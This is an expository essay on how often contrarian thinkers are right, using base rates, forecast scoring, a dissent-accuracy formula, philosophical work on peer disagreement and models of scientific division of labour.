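# Contrarian Thinkers: How Often They Are Right, and What Their Errors Cost

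## What the question asks and how an answer could be measured

The American biologist Lynn Margulis argued in 1967 that mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. *Symbiosis is woman* (Bonfante, 2026) recounts that several journals had rejected her paper and that genetic sequencing later confirmed her argument. She also denied that HIV causes AIDS. In 2011 she told Teresi, in *Lynn Margulis Says She's Not Controversial, She's Right*, that there was no evidence the virus was "an entity at all", a false claim that was dangerous to any patient who believed it.

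Economists, psychologists and historians of science have asked whether people who reject what most informed people believe are right more or less often than others. One influential answer is that they are the most likely to be badly wrong, but also the only people who can notice an error that everyone else shares. *Disagreeables and Assessors* (Gooen, 2021) comes close to this view. It divides intellectuals into "disagreeables", who are inventive, overconfident and frequently mistaken, and "assessors", who are rarely wrong but spend little effort questioning what their whole group assumes. Gooen wrote that disagreeables will be the first to speak out when everyone else is going along with something false. He offered the division as a rough guess based on anecdote, and readers soon objected that many people with new ideas are cheerful and easy to get on with.

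The answer has two parts, that dissenters are usually wrong and that groups need them to find errors, and either could be true without the other. If dissenters were wrong nine times in ten, a group might still need them, or experts who accept nearly everything in their field might find the errors during routine work. If dissenters were wrong no more often than their colleagues, we still wouldn't know who finds the errors.

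The claim that only dissenters can notice a shared error can also be made true by definition, since anyone who spots a mistake that everyone else makes is dissenting at that moment. The claim can be tested only if "dissenters" means people who dissent habitually. The test is then whether they find shared errors more often than otherwise conventional experts who dissent once and turn out to be right. Noticing an error is also easier than replacing it with something better. *"Other people are wrong" vs "I am right"*, an essay on that difference, lists ideas that its writer once found convincing and later gave up. One was that advanced civilizations have a reason to lie dormant for a long time, which rested on a misunderstanding of thermodynamics.

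### Consensus, contrarians and outsiders

The consensus on a question is the view of most people who have studied it, which can be quite different from what most of the public believes. Many people think genetically modified food is unsafe to eat, while most scientists who have studied it consider it as safe as other food. Someone who defends its safety agrees with the consensus, even if no one around them does.

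A contrarian claim contradicts the consensus on its question, so whether a claim is contrarian depends on the date and the field. The bacterial origin of mitochondria was a contrarian claim in 1967 and is textbook biology now. *How to be a usually right contrarian*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, observes that the settled results of different fields often conflict without people in either field noticing, so a person can be a contrarian in one field by repeating what is accepted in another. The answer can also depend on which experts are counted. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists, so a theist is a contrarian only in the larger group.

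A contrarian is someone who makes contrarian claims more often than their peers do, whether or not the claims are true. A single dissent or a quarrelsome manner is not enough. An outsider is someone without training or standing in the field in question. People confuse the two, probably because the best-loved stories feature someone who was both. Margulis, who had a doctorate in biology and a university post, was a contrarian but not an outsider. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes the opposite case, a pharmacist who excelled in a forecasting tournament on world events although, by her own account, she "didn't know a lot about international affairs". She was an outsider, but her task was to estimate the probabilities of events, which she could do well without disputing received opinion.

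The same person can also be a contrarian on one subject and defer to the consensus on another. In Econlib's *how confident should you be*, an economist opposes federal deposit insurance, the US government's guarantee of bank deposits, knowing that most colleagues disagree. On climate science, the same economist defers to the consensus, reasoning that an outsider who cannot say why climatologists reject an unorthodox theory has no basis for preferring it.

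A shared error is a mistake that all members of a group make for the same reason, so checking one another's work does not reveal it. For example, ten navigators who plot a course on copies of the same faulty chart will agree on the course and all run aground. Two numbers are needed to describe how well a dissenter detects such errors. The hit rate is the share of the consensus's errors that the dissenter rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the consensus's true claims that the dissenter rejects. A dissenter who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

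### Three questions that people confuse

Arguments about contrarians often conflate three questions: what share of contrarian claims is true, whether contrarian people are more accurate than others overall, and whether their few successes are worth their many failures. The answers can differ even for one person. Suppose the consensus is right on 90 of 100 questions, and someone dissents on only two, once rightly and once wrongly. Half of this person's contrarian claims are true, but they still get 90 questions right overall, the same as the consensus. Whether the dissents did any good depends on what the two questions were about.

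To find what share of contrarian claims are true, a researcher needs a list of claims drawn up before the outcomes were known. Informal tallies rarely meet that standard. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* describes how a writer who once had more sympathy for dissenters looked closely at several disputes, including the origin of Covid-19 and the nature of mental illness, and found the consensus view stronger. This is some evidence, but it covers only a handful of disputes that interested one person, who also judged which side was right.

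The accuracy of contrarian people is hard to measure because anyone who repeats expert opinion will score well on almost any quiz. Someone who agrees that black holes exist, for example, deserves no credit as a thinker for it. Slate Star Codex therefore proposes scoring only departures from expert consensus, adding points for each one that proves right and deducting points for each one that proves wrong. People who never depart from consensus are not scored. A person who stays well above zero over many departures would be showing some ability that the experts as a group lack.

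A survey might find that people who are wrong about one controversy tend to be wrong about others. That pattern could come entirely from people at the bottom of the scale, who believe in Bigfoot, astrology and much else, in which case it would not be evidence that anyone at the top is reliably better than the experts.

Hanson doubts that many contrarians are right. His Overcoming Bias post *Best Case Contrarians* starts from the proposition that accuracy, averaged over many topics, is highest at the median opinion and falls toward the extremes, where contrarians sit. The post gives no figures, and the proposition concerns averages, so a few people could still beat the median regularly. But they would need a reason, other than wanting to be exceptions, to think that they are.

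Whether a contrarian's successes justify the failures depends on how much each success gains and each failure loses, so it can be reasonable to make attempts that usually fail. Overcoming Bias argues that most contrarian bids should fail if the gains from success are high relative to the losses from failure. Suppose one attempt in twenty succeeds and gains 100, while each failure loses 2. Twenty attempts then yield 100 minus 38, a net gain of 62. If each failure loses 10 instead, the same twenty attempts produce a net loss of 90, even though the dissenter is right just as often. A false hypothesis in physics may waste a few months of somebody's time, whereas a false theory about a fatal disease can kill people, usually not the person who proposed it.

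The three questions are about whether a particular person can improve on the consensus, not whether the consensus makes mistakes, which it does constantly. To improve on it, the person must correct an error that the experts were not already correcting, without adding a larger one. *disciplined iconoclasm*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the consensus with the stock market, which constantly misprices companies but which very few investors beat. Each bet against the market takes research, so an investor who makes too many will do most of them badly, and the post suggests that people who reject one consensus after another have the same problem.

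### Base rates and selection bias

The base rate is how often something is true across a whole class of cases, before considering the details of any one case. Suppose an inventor announces a machine that produces more energy than it consumes. Before looking at the drawings, one can check how many earlier machines of that kind worked. None did, so the drawings would have to provide exceptionally strong evidence that this one does.

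Most cases are less clear, because a claim belongs to many classes at once. Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, came to believe that very large doses of vitamin C would keep people healthy. His belief belongs with both the scientific opinions of Nobel laureates, which are right fairly often, and claims that a single remedy will cure nearly everything, which are almost never right. Nobody can tell from the base rates alone which class should count for more. Anyone using a base rate should therefore try several classes and see how much the answer changes.

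Choosing cases because of how they turned out creates selection bias. People often cite Pauling, and Isaac Newton for his alchemy, as proof that brilliant people believe foolish things. According to Slate Star Codex, such examples may come to mind because the contrast is so striking. Less brilliant people may believe foolish things more often, but no one compiles examples of them.

A reader of the essay described a swindle that relies on the same distortion. The swindler telephones 1,000 people with a free stock tip, telling half of them that the price will rise and the other half that it will fall. The swindler calls back only the 500 who heard the correct prediction and splits them the same way, leaving 250, then 125. After eight rounds, about four people remain, and each has heard eight correct predictions in a row from someone who knows nothing about the market. The swindler then asks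 them for money.

Famous contrarians are selected in a similar way, though nobody intends it. Thousands of people make bold claims, and the few who turn out to be right write the books. The astronomer Carl Sagan, quoted in *disciplined iconoclasm*, answered people who took ridicule as a sign of genius by saying that the crowd laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." The remedy is to look at all of a person's checkable predictions, including the misses. Margulis is famous because one of her claims proved right, so her case can illustrate the two-part answer but is not evidence for it.

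### Scoring forecasts

Even a complete record needs a method of scoring, since people can be right for bad reasons. Another reader of Slate Star Codex gave the example of Antarctica. Aristotle supposed that there was land around the South Pole, based on little more than a feeling for symmetry. In 1814, after many voyages into southern waters had found no such land, the navigator Matthew Flinders saw "no probability" of it. Aristotle was right, but Flinders had far better grounds for his view. Flinders's mistake was to leave no room for doubt. If he had given the continent one chance in four, he would still have thought it unlikely, but he would have reasoned well.

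Forecasters can avoid that fault by stating probabilities. A judge can then check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Calibration improves with practice and does not simply reflect intelligence. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.14 between the two in survey answers from readers of the website LessWrong.

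The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

For example, two forecasters estimate the chances of five events that most informed people think unlikely: a bank failure, a currency collapse, a coup, a default and a famine. The bold forecaster gives each event a 90% chance, and the cautious forecaster gives each 20%. The bank fails, and the other four events do not happen.

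| | Bold forecaster (90% each) | Cautious forecaster (20% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank failure (happened) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |
| Each of the other four (did not happen) | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Sum over five events | 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.25 | 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |
| Brier score | 3.25 ÷ 5 = 0.65 | 0.80 ÷ 5 = 0.16 |

The bold forecaster predicted the bank failure and did far better on that event. Over all five events, the cautious forecaster does much better and is also perfectly calibrated, since one event in five, or 20%, happened. The bold forecaster did worse than someone would have by answering 50% every time.

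The bold forecaster would have scored better than the cautious one if at least three of the five events had happened. With exactly three, the bold forecaster scores 0.33 and the cautious one 0.40. If each event truly had a 20% chance and none affected the others, three or more would happen about 6% of the time. So out of a hundred bold forecasters, each with a different set of five events, about six would beat a cautious rival by luck alone.

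Skill also requires more than calibration, because the cautious forecaster could not tell which of the five events would happen. Someone who gave the bank failure 90% and the others 5% each would have scored 0.004. Defenders of contrarians have this kind of forecaster in mind, someone who agrees with informed opinion on four questions and disagrees on the fifth.

The score weights all five events equally, though their consequences can differ greatly. If the failed bank held a family's savings and the four false alarms caused only an afternoon of worry, the family would have been glad they listened to the bold forecaster, despite the score of 0.65. But the cautious forecaster's estimate of a 20% chance of losing everything would also have been a good reason to move the money.

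## Why a dissenter is usually wrong: the argument from probability

The cautious forecaster won the five-event contest because bank failures, coups and famines are rare. If the claims experts accept are false just as rarely, dissenters face the same difficulty as the bold forecaster, and most of their objections will be wrong even if their judgement is good.

Suppose the experts in a field accept 1,000 claims, 20 of which are false. Someone who knows nothing about the field and rejects 100 of the 1,000 claims at random will reject about 2 false claims and 98 true ones, so about 2% of these dissents will be correct. Rejecting more or fewer claims would not change the expected percentage, because it equals the share of accepted claims that are false.

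A second person knows the field well and has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. This person rejects 10 of the false claims and about 20 of the true ones, so about 34% of the dissents are correct. The person's judgement is impressive, since a false claim is 25 times as likely as a true one to draw an objection. Most of the objections are still mistaken because true claims are so numerous that 2% of them outnumber half of the false ones.

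In general, let q be the share of consensus claims that are false, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Correct dissents make up qH of all claims and mistaken ones make up (1 − q)F, so the chance P that a dissent is correct is:

P = qH / (qH + (1 − q)F)

A dissenter is right more often than wrong only if qH exceeds (1 − q)F, where q is the share of claims that are false, H is the share of false claims the dissenter rejects, and F is the share of true claims the dissenter rejects. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false and the dissenter rejects half of them, F must be below about 1%, or fewer than ten of the 980 true claims. The same arithmetic applies when doctors screen people without symptoms for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false alarms even if the test is good.

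Much depends on q, which researchers have tried to measure. The same two people do far better in a field with more errors:

| Share of consensus claims that are false (q) | Blind dissenter's chance of being right | Discerning dissenter's chance (H = 50%, F = 2%) | Highest F at which someone with H = 50% breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 34% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 74% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 91% | 21.4% |

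### Willingness and discernment

A radar operator can miss fewer aircraft by learning to read the screen better or by reporting fainter blips, which takes no added skill. Psychologists study such decisions with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between the operator's ability to tell aircraft from noise and the threshold for raising the alarm.

Dissenters also have a threshold for how suspicious a claim must look before they object. Discernment is how much more suspicious false claims look to them than true ones, and willingness is how low that threshold is.

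In the next table, the second person's discernment stays fixed and only the willingness changes. The table assumes that suspicion follows one bell curve for true claims and another of the same width for false claims, with centres about two standard deviations apart. That spacing produces the 50% and 2% in the example.

| Willingness to object | False claims rejected (of 20) | True claims rejected (of 980) | Share of dissents that are correct |
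|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 3 | 62% |
| Medium | 10 | 20 | 34% |
| High | 15 | 82 | 15% |
| Very high | 18 | 216 | 8% |

Dissenters who speak up more readily find more errors but also make more mistakes, and the number of mistakes grows faster. Finding 15 errors instead of 10 means rejecting another 62 true claims. The table also shows that someone who is right 62% of the time and someone who is right 8% of the time can have equally good judgement and differ only in how readily they speak up. The second person will have 18 successes and the first only 5, so anyone who counts successes will wrongly conclude that the second has better judgement.

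Scott Sumner, an economist who opposes federal deposit insurance, argued on Econlib (2024) that people should be ready to hold contrarian views, as he does about the 2008 recession, but should not make contrarianism their identity. A person who hears that "the elites" believe something and looks for evidence against it will nearly always find some, whether or not the belief is true. Sumner also described how a pundit can become famous for one bold claim, which may even be correct, and then face an audience that wants more of the same. Rival pundits compete to be more shocking, so the pundit accepts contrarian claims more and more readily without getting better at judging which are true.

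P is only the probability that the objection is correct. On a question with a dozen possible answers, the dissenter's own answer may also be wrong. If the discerning dissenter's theory is right in one out of four cases where the consensus is false, the theory has about an 8% chance of being correct, compared with 34% for the objection.

### Why the middle is hard to beat

Hanson's proposition that accuracy is highest near the median opinion has a simple statistical basis. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) explains it with the game of guessing how many sweets are in a jar. If the guesses scatter around the true number, the errors partly cancel, and the expected error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guessers. The average of 10 guesses has about a third of one person's expected error, and the average of 100 has a tenth.

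The explanation holds only if the guesses centre on the truth, and a shared error shifts that centre. Suppose each person's own error is typically 10 sweets, and everyone also guesses 5 too many because nobody has noticed the jar's thick glass base. Averaging 100 guesses reduces the individual errors to about 1, but the average is still about 5 too high, and more guessers would not change that. Someone who notices the base and guesses separately avoids the shared error but is still typically off by 10, so the crowd's average is usually closer. The best estimate is the crowd's average minus 5. Likewise, someone who has found one fault in expert opinion can correct it and keep the rest, which is usually safer than starting again alone.

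Sumner compared the contrarian to the winning bidder in an auction. Ten oil companies estimate the value of the same stretch of seabed, and the company with the highest estimate wins. Its estimate is probably too high, since the nine others thought the seabed was worth less, so a sensible bidder lowers its bid in advance. In the Econlib post, Sumner proposed treating opinions the same way, giving a weight of f to one's own view and 1 − f to the consensus. He admitted that f is hard to determine and would differ between religion, science and the price of a house.

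Hanson's best case for contrarians, in the Overcoming Bias post, concerns conformity traps, in which everyone does something harmful because everyone else does it. He imagined salmon at the mouth of a river, about to swim up it to mate. Only a third survive the round trip, so one salmon suggests that they all stay and mate in the sea. The others have reason to be suspicious, because a weak swimmer would say the same thing. But Hanson named four other kinds of salmon that are also more likely to suggest this: those that can recognise a good mate without the test of the river, those that are better at seeing traps and judging their size, those that can see where an alternative would best start, and those, such as the young, that have invested little in the existing arrangement.

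The first three have better discernment, which means a higher H, a lower F or both. The fourth kind is mostly more willing to dissent, because they lose less by leaving. They would also have better discernment only if the others were too invested to see the problem. The weak swimmers add objections unrelated to whether the river is worth the trouble.

A listener who hears only the speech cannot tell a discerning dissenter from a blind one. If, in the example of 1,000 claims, there are nine blind dissenters for every discerning one, and each blind dissenter rejects a tenth of all the claims, the ten together make about 930 objections, of which 28 are correct. The listener should therefore give any one objection a 3% chance of being right, although the discerning person's objections are right 34% of the time. Hanson accepted this consequence. *Is my view contrarian?* quotes a passage in which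 he wrote that neutral outsiders should give most contrarian views a lower probability than standard ones, though perhaps one high enough to justify a closer look. Contrarians who want more credence than that should point to outside indicators that go with being right, such as a record that others can check.

The formula doesn't cover much of Hanson's best case, because people in a conformity trap may have no false beliefs. Investors may back cryptocurrency because other investors do, even if they think little of it, and academics may use more mathematics than a problem needs because their colleagues respect it. Someone who refuses to go along in these cases may not be disputing anyone's beliefs.

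Hanson also thought that contrarians should choose unusual questions over unusual answers. In *Prefer Contrarian Questions*, he argued that academics favour topics that are fashionable or let them show off difficult methods, so they can neglect important topics that offer neither. The consensus about which topics deserve attention is therefore wrong more often than the consensus about the answers, which means a higher q for the contrarian. In *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*, he added that a lack of supporters is weaker evidence against a view than it seems, because most people prefer credit to influence and do better by rejecting an odd idea now and adopting it later if it succeeds.

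### When incentives leave errors in place

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to identify where q is high. His main example was the Bank of Japan, which he believed had kept its monetary policy too tight for years. A trader who knows that a share is too cheap can make money by buying it, and the buying corrects the price. Nobody outside the Bank of Japan could make money by correcting its policy, so an error there could last even after competent economists had pointed it out. An amateur should therefore expect to lose against the stock market but may sometimes be justified in believing a central bank is wrong.

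Hanson's counterargument, though not addressed to Yudkowsky, was that poor incentives for experts do not make amateurs any better. In *You May Be a Contrarian, but That Doesn't Necessarily Make You Correct*, he agreed that conventional wisdom contains many mistakes where people have priorities other than accuracy. But he argued that a contrarian gains from this only by caring substantially more about accuracy than those people do, and that contrarians tend to give themselves the benefit of the doubt on that point.

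Both can be right under the formula. Weak incentives raise q, which helps every dissenter, including a blind one. But at a q of 30%, the blind dissenter is still wrong 70% of the time. The discerning one is right 91% of the time because of the difference between H and F, which does not come from other people's incentives.

Lewis doubted that incentives often raise q as much as critics suppose. A drug company wants evidence that its product works, and the easiest way to get that evidence is to have a product that works, so even a badly biased industry finds effective drugs more often than chance would. He asked anyone who dismisses a group of experts as biased or careless, "How are you better?" If ideology distorts the views of professional economists, it probably distorts those of amateur economists too, and the professionals still know more economics.

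Yudkowsky himself warned against finding broken institutions everywhere. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, he described a sloppy thinker who can always dismiss physicists, even on the Higgs boson, as part of a broken academic system. "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it", he wrote, and he compared this to being blind. Such a person rejects everything, and so is right no more often than someone who picks claims at random. He also thought people seldom need a theory of incentives to discover a failure. They usually learn that American health care works badly, for example, by reading economists who describe its faults in detail. A reader who does that relies on the economists' discernment and only has to judge which economists to trust.

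### What should the dissenter believe?

The formula gives the chance that a dissent is correct before anyone looks at the arguments for it. Philosophers disagree about how much it should matter that the dissenter has looked at them and finds them convincing.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the view, called the equal weight view, that when an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in such a disagreement. If the adviser is an epistemic peer, someone you consider as likely as yourself to be right when the two of you disagree, that probability is 50%. If the adviser is the whole body of experts, it is P. So when the discerning dissenter with a 34% success rate finds a seemingly good argument against a consensus claim, they should still conclude that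 the claim is probably true.

In Elga's main argument, you and a friend have always been equally good at judging close finishes in horse races. You see horse A win and your friend sees horse B win. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, the disagreement would give you some evidence that you are the better judge. After many such races, with no photographs to settle them, you would become almost certain that you were a much better judge, just by blaming most of the disagreements on your friend. Elga considered that absurd, so he concluded that you should be only 50% confident that you are right.

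*Epistemology of Disagreement* (David Christensen, 2007) defends a similar position through everyday cases. Two friends with equally good records of dividing restaurant bills in their heads get $43 and $45 for each person's share. Christensen argued that each should then give the two answers roughly equal credence. In another case, two doctors have the same evidence about a dying patient, but each gives 65% to a different one of two possible diagnoses. The first doctor's preferred diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thought it would be wrong for that doctor to order the treatment while admitting that the colleague's opinion was just as reasonable.

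The equal weight view seems to leave nobody entitled to an opinion on anything controversial. Elga replied that people rarely regard their opponents on such matters as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann set all the related questions aside, she would have no definite opinion about Beth's reliability, and the equal weight view would have no definite implication for what she should believe.

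This answer helps contrarians less than it first appears to. Anyone who rejects most of what a field teaches, including a crank, can call its experts unreliable for the same reason that Ann discounts Beth. Estimating H and F without assuming the conclusion requires questions that both sides agree on how to settle. Such questions are common with bills and weather forecasts but rare in disputes about ethics.

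In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly objected that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a hypothesis to a degree of 0.2. You correctly believe it to that degree, while an equally able colleague misjudges the evidence and believes it to a degree of 0.8. Under the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5, although only one of you made a mistake. If the evidence instead supports 0.3, two people who wrongly arrive at 0.7 and 0.9 would settle on 0.8 and count as reasonable, just because each had met someone who made the same kind of mistake.

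Kelly concluded that a person should weigh both the evidence and other people's opinions of it, which he called the total evidence view. This view supports lone dissenters less than his objection suggests. He described a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently declares it faulty. Kelly held that the mathematician should become less confident even though the proof is good, since a person who reasons badly can feel just as certain as one who reasons well. As more peers weigh in independently, their opinions count for more, and with enough of them the original evidence hardly matters.

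The argument is weaker when people do not judge independently. Kelly cited the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation almost all accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Students had evidently learned the answer from their teachers, so a hundred of them provided much less evidence than a hundred separate judgements would have. An apparent consensus of thousands may rest on the judgement of a few, which makes a shared error more likely.

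Kelly's objection limits how one may use the formula but does not refute it. H and F are averages over many dissents, and a particular dissent may be much better than the dissenter's average. A proof that its author has checked five times should be compared with other proofs checked five times, which are more often sound than first drafts. Kelly explains in a similar way why one may sometimes ignore a peer. If a friend says that each person's share of the bill is $450, and the whole bill is less than that, one can tell that the answer is wrong without knowing the friend's record. The dissenter may use any such fact to narrow the comparison, but may not use the feeling of being right.

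Lewis took the most demanding position, that one's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally able person. On any question that experts have studied, this means believing roughly what they believe. He granted that mavericks are sometimes right and experts wrong, but thought that mavericks are wrong more often. People with a reputation as good contrarians seemed to him like venture capitalists, whose bold guesses come true more often than chance but less than half the time. He gave no figures for this impression, but it describes someone much like the dissenter with a 34% success rate.

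Lewis advises anyone with a decisive argument to find out whether the experts already know it. Introductory economics seems to prove that minimum wages destroy jobs, yet a poll of 38 economic experts in the United States found them fairly evenly divided on whether this would happen to low-skilled workers' jobs. The experts have taken the introductory course, so they presumably know something more. If the argument is new, its inventor can show it to them and see whether they change their minds. Lewis also passed on a suggestion to settle the matter with a bet. The contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the argument, and the sceptic pays if the expert is persuaded. Otherwise the contrarian pays.

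Critics of this position ask which experts one should consult. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, would have said the opposite. Lewis conceded that choosing between such groups requires some of the judgement that modesty was supposed to replace. A second problem is that most philosophers reject such a strong form of modesty, so a modest person ought to reject it too. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepted that this refutes the view that one should always give ground when others disagree, and exempted beliefs about disagreement itself from the rule. Lewis adopted a similar exemption, which he admitted was inelegant.

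Yudkowsky objected that modest people compare themselves with too broad a class. People who are dreaming usually believe they are awake. If a third of the moments in which people believe this occur in dreams, the modest rule would have you give only a 67% chance to being awake now. You can be more confident than that, because waking life differs from dreaming in ways that a waking person can notice, even if a dreamer cannot. Similarly, he thought, a person who has studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them should not have to assume they are only as reliable as the average person who thinks they reason well.

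It is fair to choose a narrower class, and the formula allows it, but it is hard to know that the practice worked. Nearly everyone who is awake can tell that they are, whereas many people who believe they reason unusually well are mistaken. To justify the narrower class, a contrarian would need a record of past dissents that includes the failures.

Lewis wanted people to go on thinking for themselves, and he suggested that they keep two probabilities. One is the probability "by my lights", based only on one's own reading of the evidence, and the other takes everyone else's view into account. He recommended publishing the first, because mixing the two distorts the average of people's published probabilities. Suppose Adam gives a claim a probability of 0.8, and Beatrice and Charlie each arrive at 0.4 on their own. The average is 0.53. If Beatrice hears from Adam first and reports a compromise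 of 0.6, Charlie will calculate an average of 0.6, unknowingly counting part of Adam's opinion twice.

The macroeconomist Sumner works this way. In a passage that Lewis quoted, Sumner compared himself to a worker ant who pushes the profession toward the truth by reaching conclusions independently of it. He added that if he became dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy instead of his own.

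## Why groups may need dissenters, and what dissenters cost them

Sumner's worker ant can help the colony even if it is usually wrong, as long as it makes different mistakes from the other ants. People who check one another's work catch only the mistakes they do not share.

### How a shared error survives checking

Suppose the experts in a field accept 1,000 claims, 100 of which are false. Ninety of the false claims come from ordinary slips, such as a misread instrument or a mistake in algebra. Each checker has a 30% chance of noticing a given slip, independently of the other checkers. The other ten false claims all follow from one false assumption that every checker accepts, so nobody notices them.

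| Number of checkers | Slips found (of 90) | Errors from the shared assumption found (of 10) | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0 | 73 |
| 5 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 87 | 0 | 13 |
| 20 | 90 | 0 | 10 |

Ten checkers find nearly all the slips, so adding more helps little. Even a thousand would miss the last ten errors, which come from an assumption the checkers share. Their agreement is good evidence that few slips remain, but it is no evidence that the assumption is true.

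An eleventh checker like the first ten would find about 0.8 more errors on average. An outsider who doesn't accept the assumption would find about 1.25 more, even with only a 10% chance of noticing any given error of either kind. Working alone, the outsider would find 10 errors and an ordinary checker 27, so the outsider is the more useful addition only because ten competent people have already done the ordinary checking.

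This leaves out false alarms. If the outsider is a blind dissenter, who finds a tenth of the errors by rejecting a tenth of everything, they will also reject 90 true claims. Someone then has to answer 100 objections to gain 1.25 corrections. If each answer takes a day, each correction takes 80 days of work, which is worthwhile if the error is killing patients but not if it concerns the date of a minor poem.

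Insiders would need an outsider to notice the ten errors only if every insider accepted the assumption and accepting it hid every sign that it was false. Those conditions rarely hold. If each of 300 specialists independently had a 1% chance of questioning the assumption in a given year, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of them would. Ordinary work can also expose a false assumption, as when the navigators with the faulty chart learn about the fault because a ship hits a rock. And outsiders may hold the same assumption, or know too little to see what follows from dropping it.

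A weaker and more plausible claim is that a group will find its shared errors sooner if some members think differently from the rest. Those members could be specialists who dissent once in their lives. But a lone specialist's doubts achieve little if no one follows them up, so how a group divides its work also matters.

### Prize-seekers and pure truth-seekers

Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which they thought burning things released. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined that an experiment in 1787 lowered the support for this theory from 51% to 49%. If every chemist always adopted the better-supported theory, they would all soon have switched, and nobody would have been left to see whether the old theory could recover. Kitcher thought that a ruler in charge of science would want some chemists to switch more slowly. He was grateful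 for stubborn minorities, such as the few geologists, among them Alexander du Toit, who kept developing continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to rule it out.

His model concerns a molecule whose structure chemists want to know. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. The chance that a method succeeds rises with the number of people using it, quickly at first and then more slowly, according to p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here n is the number of people, p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour, and k is how quickly it responds to extra workers. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. The best number of people to put on the X-rays, out of N chemists, is then:

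n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.1. If all the chemists use X-rays, the community has a 60% chance of success. The best division, with 53 on X-rays and 47 on models, raises the chance to 89%. Chemists who each choose the method with the better prospects will never reach that division.

Selfish chemists would come close to the best division of labor. Kitcher supposed that they all want a prize, and that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. When all 100 use X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize, while the first to switch to model-building would have almost a 3% chance. Chemists therefore keep switching until about 68 use X-rays and 32 build models, and the community's chance of success is again about 89%.

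This arrangement can fail if a method needs many people before it achieves anything. The first chemist to switch would then gain nothing, and the whole community could stay with X-rays. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors could solve the problem by moving their whole teams at once. For the question of shared errors, a more serious limitation is that he assumes the chemists know how promising each method is. If they all wrongly believed that model-building was hopeless, no prize would tempt any of them to try it.

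### Pursuing an idea without believing it

The 32 model-builders agree with the other 68 chemists that X-rays are more likely to succeed. Pursuing an idea, or working on it, is different from believing it is true, a distinction Kitcher took from the philosopher Larry Laudan. Kitcher added that the distinction does not by itself explain why anyone should work on the weaker idea, because someone working alone who wants the truth should normally pursue the theory most likely to be true. The reason to pursue a less likely theory is that other people are already working on the favourite.

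Someone can therefore accept the formula's result that their dissent is probably wrong and still spend a career on it. A geologist in 1930 could have given continental drift a 10% chance and thought it worth a few people's time. Those odds would not have justified believing it, or acting on it where other people bore the risk. A doctor may reasonably study an unlikely treatment in a careful trial but should not prescribe it to patients as if it worked.

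People may find it hard to spend decades on an idea they think is probably false. Kitcher allowed that perseverance, personal investment and loyalty may keep scientists working on neglected ideas, and that even baser motives can serve the community. Overconfidence could have the same effect. The group would then benefit from a researcher's mistaken certainty, though nobody else would have a reason to share it.

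### Simulations of mavericks

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists exploring a research topic, represented as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one way to study the topic, and its height represents how significant the resulting findings are. Most of the grid is flat, but there are two hills. The scientists start on flat ground and can learn a square's height only by visiting it or reading the reports of earlier visitors.

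The simulated scientists followed one of three rules:

- Controls ignored everyone else and tried to walk uphill.
- Followers preferred neighbouring squares that others had already visited and found significant.
- Mavericks also tried to go uphill, but they preferred squares that nobody had visited.

Mavericks appeared to do far better than followers. Ten mavericks found the tops of both hills in 99% of runs, while ten followers never did. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to 400 followers, the share of significant squares that the group explored rose from 17% to 28%. They concluded that mavericks stimulate followers and that the best community probably has many followers and a few mavericks. But groups made up entirely of mavericks did even better, so the case for a mixed community depended on their assumption that mavericks are more expensive, which the model did not include.

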